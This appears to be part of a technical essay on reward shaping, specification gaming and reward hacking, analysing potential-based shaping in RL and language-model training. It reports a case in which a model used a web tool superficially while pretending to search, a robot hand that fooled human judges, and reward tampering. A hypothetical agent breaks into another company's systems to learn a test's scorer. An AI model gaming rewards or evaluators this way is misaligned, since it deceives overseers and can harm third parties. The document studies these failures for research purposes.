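*Proof-of-Use* (2025), a study of research agents, calls this kind of failure "tool-call hacking". *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a typical form, in which an agent runs a search because the procedure requires it and then guesses the answer from what it already knows.

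According to a passage from OpenAI's account quoted by a forum user, Jayjader, a bug in the training of GPT-5.1 accidentally rewarded superficial use of the web tool. The model learned to use the browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched. OpenAI called this "Calculator Hacking" and found that it made up most of the model's deceptive behaviour after release. Because that is a share of the deceptive answers only, it can't be used to work out how often users met one. The passage also doesn't give the size of the accidental reward, and it is unclear whether the model could collect it more than once per answer. Still, one would expect a bonus for merely using the web to produce this behaviour, since typing a sum into a browser is about the easiest action that counts.

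A common proposal is to check each tool call and reward only the useful ones. This is still a step reward, so an agent can collect more of it by splitting one useful search into five. *Proof-of-Use* also warns that models may learn to game whatever monitors their intermediate steps. If a developer wants searches only because they lead to right answers, the reward for right answers already covers them. If the developer wants answers to be based on sources regardless of whether this makes them more accurate, the task reward should include that requirement, which means measuring whether the answer depends on what the search returned.

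### When an agent forgets

The tree argument assumes that the model sees everything it has written, but long-running agents often don't. Yang and colleagues describe systems that periodically replace the history with the original prompt and a summary, and others that erase intermediate thoughts once they are no longer needed. Many cut off the oldest text when the context is full.

States can then recur. Suppose an agent gets a bonus for each search. If a search finds nothing new and the program condenses the agent's history to the same summary as before, the agent is back where it started and can earn the bonus again, like the learner that paces in the corridor. A model that repeats one line until the copies fill its context window is in a similar position, because another copy leaves the window's contents unchanged. The theory implies that such loops can occur, but finding out how often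 agents fall into them would take an experiment. A step reward therefore has to pass the tests for loops as well as the test of equal totals.

### Potentials for text

A step reward that passes the test needs a potential for unfinished text and a common value for every finished answer. Zhang and colleagues suggest a potential based on how much the model still has to write. They trained a network to predict the value of a task in which every token costs 1 − γ. If n tokens remain, this value is

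−(1 − γⁿ),

which lies between −1 and 0 and rises as the end approaches. They use the prediction as Φ and set it to 0 at the end marker.

With γ = 0.99, a text with 100 tokens to go has a potential of −0.634. A token that leaves 99 to go, as predicted, earns 0.01. One that opens a shortcut and leaves 50 earns 0.243, and one that starts a digression and leaves 200 loses 0.223. Over the whole answer, the discounted rewards sum to −Φ(prompt), whatever its length. The potential therefore gives earlier feedback about length without making short answers score higher, as a length penalty would.

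The cancellation requires the learner to discount by the same γ used in the potential formula, but most language-model training doesn't discount at all. If a developer kept γ = 0.99 in the formula but added up the rewards without discounting, every token written far from the end would add almost 0.01 points that no later penalty cancels, so padding would again increase the total reward. Using Φ(s′) − Φ(s) instead avoids this.

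Zhang and colleagues recommend freezing the predictor, even though its predictions depend on the model whose texts it was trained on, and that model changes. They caution that if the predictor is trained further as the model changes, the guarantee "no longer applies directly". *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) takes the opposite position for learners with other tasks, relying on Devlin and Kudenko's proof that potentials may change over time.

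The two positions are compatible. Suppose one version of the predictor scores a whole answer and gives the prompt a potential of −0.6. With γ = 1, the added rewards for every answer to that prompt then total 0.6. If an update changes the prompt's potential to −0.5, the added rewards for every new answer total 0.5. The ranking of the answers within each batch stays the same. Even a change of predictor in the middle of an answer preserves the ranking if the program follows Devlin and Kudenko's rule for changing potentials. Wang and colleagues point out that results on changing potentials do not cover arbitrary bonuses that vary over time. The guarantee about which answers are best can therefore still hold under joint training, but the learning signal gets worse because any value estimates that the learner formed under the old potential are now inaccurate. How much this matters is unknown, since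 Zhang and colleagues did no reinforcement learning with their predictor.

Other proposals claim the guarantee without meeting its condition on the final potential. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) adds a "thinking bonus" as a difference of potentials and states a theorem that the optimal policy doesn't change. But the prompt has a potential of 0, so the differences add up to the finished answer's bonus, which varies between answers. The answer with the highest total reward may still be correct if the bonus is small or well designed, but the theory of potentials doesn't ensure it.

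Chu (2026), in *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, makes a similar claim. Chu argues that the added rewards don't depend on the policy because they depend only on the first and last states. But a language model's last state is the answer, which the policy chooses, so the added rewards do depend on the policy. Chu also trains the added term to help rank preferred answers above rejected ones, which it could not do if both had the same total. With this term, LLaMA-3-8B solved 53.4% of the MATH problems, compared with 44.5% under the same training method without it. The improvement may well be real, but it would come from a better objective rather than from faster learning of the old one.

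A potential can end at different values for different attempts without doing harm, provided the higher values go to the attempts that the task rewards. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) considers a potential for proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The potential rises along a correct proof, drops at the first error and is highest for a proof that succeeds. The step rewards therefore add up to a total that favours successful proofs, as the task reward does. The paper presents this as a model for good step rewards and does not claim a formal guarantee.

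Proposals for text tend to let the final potential differ between answers, because a fixed final potential would leave the step rewards with little influence on what the model learns. GRPO, a popular training method, has the model write several answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's total reward with the group's average. If the step rewards of every answer add up to the same total, they cancel out of this comparison and have no effect. Other methods credit each token with all later rewards. With a potential of 0 at the end, the later step rewards from state s add up to −Φ(s), whichever token comes next, so they can reduce the noise in the updates but on average don't push the model towards any token. A safe potential can speed up learning more directly if the learner updates its estimates from other estimates, as Q-learning does. Yang and colleagues find that nearly all language-model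 training uses full totals instead, so step rewards that noticeably steer such a model usually do so by changing which answers score best.

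## How misleading shaping relates to misspecified rewards and specification gaming

A pseudo-reward that changes which behaviour scores best turns a correct reward into an incorrect one. A task reward can also be wrong before anyone adds to it, and a learner can misbehave even when the reward is correct. These problems need different repairs. A designer can remove or convert a harmful pseudo-reward, but that won't correct a task reward that was wrong from the start.

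### Misspecification, gaming and hacking

A reward function is misspecified when it ranks some behaviours differently from what its designer wants. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. A student who copies a classmate's homework to get a good mark is gaming the specification. Krakovna and colleagues count the training environment and any added rewards as part of the specification, so their examples include a simulated robot that was supposed to walk but hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, which the simulator's faulty physics allowed.

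The announcement of a public list of such cases, *Specification gaming examples in AI*, reserves the term "specification gaming" for clear hacks rather than suboptimal solutions, so a robot that falls over because it has had too little training does not count. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) dislike both "specification gaming" and "reward hacking" because these terms imply that the learner is at fault for correctly optimizing a flawed objective.

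Reward hacking has a formal definition, which Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, describe as the first. It compares the true reward, which expresses what the designer cares about, with a proxy, which the learner receives. Let J(π) be the expected discounted sum of rewards under policy π. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ with

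J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

A proxy reward is hackable if a learner can switch from one policy to another and gain proxy reward while losing true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy and true rewards are unhackable.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. If the robot gets 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, its reward and the owner's are unhackable as long as it always cleans the same set of rooms. But if it gets a point only for the attic, it scores higher by cleaning the attic alone than by cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer to have those two cleaned.

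Random choices make even the harmless version hackable. A robot that cleans the whole house one day in ten and otherwise does nothing averages 0.2 points, and the owner averages 0.3. A robot that cleans only the kitchen every day gets 0 points, and the owner gets 1. Skalse and colleagues prove that, if random policies are allowed, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them rates all policies equally. This result still holds when only policies close to the best under the proxy are considered.

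Almost every proxy is hackable by this definition, which Skalse and colleagues concede may be too strict. For example, a dishwashing robot would get a low proxy reward and a high true reward for solving climate change, but it is very unlikely to discover how to do that while learning to wash dishes. They also stress that a learner won't necessarily hack a hackable reward.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead compares the learner with a base policy, such as typical human driving. A learner is hacking a proxy reward if the proxy is correlated with the true reward under the base policy but the learner earns less true reward than the base policy does. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition, calls it less strict than the one from Skalse and colleagues, and proves that its repaired rewards are not hackable in this sense.

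Whether the unprofitable loop in the flight game counts as hacking depends on the definition. Flying the loop perfectly earns less task reward than the best policy, but more than the median player in the control group earned. It would therefore not count as hacking if the control group is the base policy.

### A correct reward with a harmful addition

Shaping is misleading when the designer starts with a task reward that ranks behaviours correctly and adds a pseudo-reward that makes the ranking wrong. The task reward serves as the true reward, and the shaped reward is a misspecified proxy for it. A learner that paces in the corridor to collect the shaped reward is gaming the specification.

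In his doctoral thesis, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse (2025) shows that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when the designer can turn one into the other by adding a potential-based term, multiplying by a positive number, and moving reward between the possible results of an action without changing the action's average reward.

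A heavy penalty for stepping back in the corridor is none of these, although the best policy is still to walk straight to the goal. If the corridor has the side door worth 2 points, a learner that reaches the goal after a few steps back can earn more task reward than one that takes the door, but a large enough penalty leaves it with less shaped reward. The shaped reward is therefore hackable, though only a learner that fails to reach the best policy could be misled into taking the door.

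If the task reward itself is wrong, the learner can maximize it and still do something the designer doesn't want. Removing the pseudo-rewards doesn't fix this, because the fault is in the task reward.

A learner may also interfere with the process that produces the reward, which is called reward tampering. Krakovna and colleagues imagine an advanced system that hijacks its own computer and sets its reward to a high value. A milder example is a navigation system that makes users easier to satisfy by nudging them towards destinations that are easy to reach. Skalse and colleagues treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking, but note that the boundary is imprecise because a reward function could penalize tampering whenever its effects show up in the state.

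A learner can acquire the wrong goal from a correct reward. Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022), in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, trained a learner to visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training, an expert visited the spheres correctly, and the learner found that following the expert brought reward. When the researchers replaced the expert with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the learner followed it and kept losing points. A learner in an unprofitable loop instead collects a high shaped reward, so checking the reward a learner receives can help distinguish the two faults.

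To decide whether a failure is due to misleading shaping, one can check whether the task has a separate reward and whether removing the added reward would make the intended behaviour the best policy again. The bicycle example meets both conditions, since reaching the goal was the task and the progress bonus was an addition. However, the learner may still not find the best policy after the addition is removed. In the larger DoorKey task, learners without any added reward succeeded in only 2.3% of episodes.

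### A racing boat, a brick and a robot hand

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known loop in this literature, which comes from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players score by hitting targets along the course, and the game does not directly reward progress towards the finish. The researchers had assumed that a high score would mean a good race. Instead, their learner found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored about 20% more than human players on average, and more than is possible by completing the course normally.

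Krakovna and colleagues present the boat as a case of bad shaping, in which a shaping reward for hitting targets changed the best policy. But OpenAI's account doesn't describe adding the points for targets to a reward for finishing the race. The researchers used the game's score as the whole reward, and without the points for targets, the learner would have had nothing to learn from. The example therefore fails both parts of the test, which means that by this standard the task reward itself was wrong.

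The targets count as shaping only if we treat finishing the race, the goal the researchers had in mind, as a task reward. Either way, the loop is profitable because the learner can keep collecting points from the targets in the lagoon, whereas the course ends. But the fix is different when finishing has no reward of its own. If the designer replaced the target points with differences of potential, every way of playing would earn the same total, and the learner would have no reason to race. Rewarding each target only once would stop the circling but still not reward a fast finish, so the designer has to specify what counts as a good race.

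OpenAI suggested letting the learner imitate human players, adding human feedback, or inferring a common-sense goal from many similar games. Each approach aims to supply the missing goal, which is consistent with the diagnosis that the task reward was wrong.

The case of a robot hand that was supposed to stack a red brick on a blue one is harder to classify. According to Krakovna and colleagues, the reward depended on the height of the red brick's bottom face, so the learner flipped the brick over instead of lifting it. They use the case to show that outcomes are hard to specify. According to a reply to a reader in the online discussion of *Specification gaming*, however, the learner received a fixed shaping reward for grasping the brick when its bottom face was more than 3 centimetres up.

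If there was a separate reward for stacking, as the word "shaping" suggests, this was misleading shaping, though without a loop. In that case, removing the bonus would make stacking the best policy again. A designer who had read only the shorter description would probably have changed the definition of a stacked brick instead, for example by requiring its top face to be above its bottom face.

In another case that Krakovna and colleagues describe, people judged whether a robot hand had grasped an object, and the program learned a reward from their judgements. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be grasping it. The learned reward itself was wrong because it depended on what the people could see, and there was no added reward to remove. One could also call this tampering, since the hand interfered with the view on which the reward depended, so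 the case shows why the boundary with tampering is imprecise.

### Published rewards for self-driving cars

Designers often do not write down a separate task reward. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving and were confident that 13 used shaping, while another two arguably did. Some rewarded a car for staying near the centre of its lane, passing other vehicles or steering straight. One penalized changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian.

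Knox and colleagues call shaping unsafe if the designers neither use a method with a known guarantee nor argue persuasively that their rewards do no harm. They examined ten publications closely, often with their authors' help, and eight used shaping. None of the eight separated the shaping rewards from the true reward or discussed any guarantee. Only two acknowledged that they were shaping rewards, and only one discussed the drawbacks. Its designers reported that their car didn't take the best line around the track, partly because it always tried to stay in the centre.

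The classification is partly subjective, as Knox and colleagues admit, because without a written task reward it is unclear what counts as an addition. They therefore also tested each reward function as a whole, by comparing a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Nine of the ten reward functions allowed the comparison, and seven of those nine gave the car that crashed a higher total reward than the parked car.

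For the two that ranked these drives correctly, Knox and colleagues calculated how often a car could crash before staying parked became the better choice. Suppose a reward function gives 10 points per kilometre and subtracts 100 for a collision. On a trip of 10 kilometres, arriving is worth 100 points, crashing halfway is worth 50 − 100 = −50, and staying parked is worth 0. If the car arrives with probability p, driving is as good as staying parked when

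100p − 50(1 − p) = 0,

which gives p = 1/3. The car then crashes on two trips out of three. Three trips cover 10 + 5 + 5 = 20 kilometres and include two crashes, so this reward function favours driving over parking for any car that manages more than 10 kilometres per crash.

In this example, driving and parking score the same when the collision penalty equals what the car earns between crashes. The penalty would have to be 1 million points to favour parking for any car that crashes more than once in 100,000 kilometres. With a penalty below 50 points, driving would score higher than staying parked even if the car were certain to crash halfway.

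All nine reward functions favoured driving even for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues' estimate for a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17. A gap that large leaves plenty of room for error in the comparison. The estimate for drunk teenagers is rough, and one of the reward functions was for a racing video game, where crashes are less serious. Knox and colleagues also left out discounting, which nearly all the publications used in training.

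These figures do not show how much of the fault came from shaping. Without discounting, a potential-based shaping term adds the same total to all three drives if they start in the same place and end with a potential of 0, so it could not have caused the fault. In the example above, the collision penalty is too small, and removing a bonus for staying in lane would not change that. Several of these reward functions probably combined unsafe shaping with a wrong task reward.

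Designers may have kept the penalties low because a car crashes often early in training, and with a realistic penalty it might learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest specifying the realistic penalty in the task reward, starting training with a lower one, and raising it to the realistic level as the car improves. The difference between the two penalties is then a temporary pseudo-reward, and once it is gone, the learner is optimizing the task reward.

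Knox and colleagues saw no blatantly catastrophic loops in these publications. All eight groups that described their design process had tuned the reward by trial and error until the car drove acceptably, which would tend to remove any loop they could see. This tuning might not remove a loop that appears only with longer training, a different learning algorithm or a new road. Knox and colleagues recommend reporting the total task reward and the total shaped reward separately. A loop would then show up as a rising shaped total with a flat or falling task total. The review covers research published by about 2020, so its counts are weak evidence about the cars on the road today.

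### Whether potential-based shaping prevents reward hacking

Potential-based shaping would have ruled out some of these failures, and some researchers describe it as protection against reward hacking. Forbes, Gupta and Villalobos-Arias (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, offer their method as a safety measure that prevents learners from hacking curiosity bonuses. Lidayan and colleagues write that their potentials can avoid reward hacking, by which they mean that a learner maximizes the shaped reward at the expense of the underlying reward. Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

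1. A learner is hacking its reward if maximizing what it receives makes it do badly at what the designer cares about.
2. The task reward expresses what the designer cares about.
3. Adding a potential-based pseudo-reward does not change how the task reward ranks policies.
4. The learner finds a policy that is at or near the top of that ranking.
5. Therefore the learner does well at what the designer cares about.

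The claim that the ranking of policies stays the same is the most secure step. It covers all policies, though some accounts present it as a guarantee about the optimal policy only. As shown earlier, a potential lowers the value of a starting state by the same amount under every policy, so the differences in value between policies stay the same.

For the same reason, adding a potential does not correct a task reward that differs from what the designer wants. If circling in the lagoon scores 500 points more than finishing the race, it will still do so after the designer adds any potential. Similarly, a reward function that favours driving even when the car crashes every 11 kilometres will still favour it.

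Skalse and colleagues' theorem makes it doubtful that a task reward ever captures everything the designer cares about. A reward for a narrow task that leaves out anything else people value will generally be hackable relative to their broader values. Skalse and colleagues therefore recommend using learned rewards only to train a policy in a controlled setting, then checking the policy before deploying it. This advice applies however the designer shapes the reward, but their strict definition of hackability weakens it somewhat, because it counts many reversals that would never occur in practice.

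The argument also requires a task reward separate from the additions. The designer doesn't have to know the task reward when choosing the potential, because the theorem holds for every task reward, but the learner must receive it as part of its reward. The eight driving publications did not identify which part of their reward was the task reward. Any reward function can be divided in many ways, and if the designer calls all of it the task reward, the addition is 0 and the theorem holds trivially, even if the car drives badly.

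The assumption that the learner finds a good policy is empirical, and the theorem does not support it. In *RHYVE*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm first with a generous guiding reward and then with a reward closer to the actual task. In one version, they tried to smooth the switch by adding a potential-based term that used the learner's value estimates from before the switch as the potential. The table shows average success rates over eight training runs per method.

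| Training | Highest success | Success at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Later reward from the start | 21.5% | 2.2% |
| Switch after a warm-up | 38.9% | 16.3% |
| Same switch with a potential-based term | 31.4% | 3.6% |

If the potential was 0 at the end of each episode, the added term left the ranking of policies unchanged, yet the learner ended up with a much worse policy. Results varied a lot between runs, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Wu and colleagues warn that old value estimates can carry outdated or noisy information into the new stage of training. The guarantee that the ranking stays the same would hold even if every learner failed, because it concerns which policies are better, not which ones a learner reaches.

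A potential does not protect the reward signal either. If a learner can set its own reward to the maximum, doing so remains just as attractive after the designer adds a potential. The argument does show that potential-based shaping creates no new conflict with the task reward. That is enough to support Forbes and colleagues' claim about curiosity bonuses, and Lidayan and colleagues' claim if the underlying reward is right, but neither claim extends to reward hacking in general.

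### An accidental bonus and a missing penalty

In 2022, Skalse and colleagues wrote that reward hacking had usually been avoidable in practice. OpenAI has since described a case, "Calculator Hacking", in a released model, GPT-5.1. It closely resembles misleading shaping because a bug rewarded superficial use of the web tool. If the rest of the reward was sound, removing that reward should make honest tool use the best policy again.

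A learner can also find a harmful shortcut when nobody has added anything to the task reward. For example, an AI agent taking a cybersecurity test might be able to break into another company's computers to find out how the test's scorer works. If passing is worth 1 point and knowing how the scorer works raises the agent's chance of passing from 40% to 60%, finding out is worth up to 0.2 points when breaking in carries no penalty. Training on many tasks with such a reward would favour agents that investigate the scorer.

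The fault is in the task reward, which gives points for passing and deducts none for breaking in. This calculation includes no pseudo-reward to remove, and adding a potential-based one would leave the advantage of 0.2 points unchanged.

If an agent did break in, that alone would not show that it had learned to do so in this way. It might instead have acquired a goal that its training reward did not favour, like the learner that followed the wrong guide around the spheres. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know which rewards the agent received in training and, ideally, train similar agents without the suspect ones.

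To make such break-ins unattractive, a developer has to change the ranking of policies, which a potential-based term cannot do. In the example, a penalty of more than 0.2 points would be enough if the program detected every break-in, but it would have to be more than 2 points if the program detected only one in ten.
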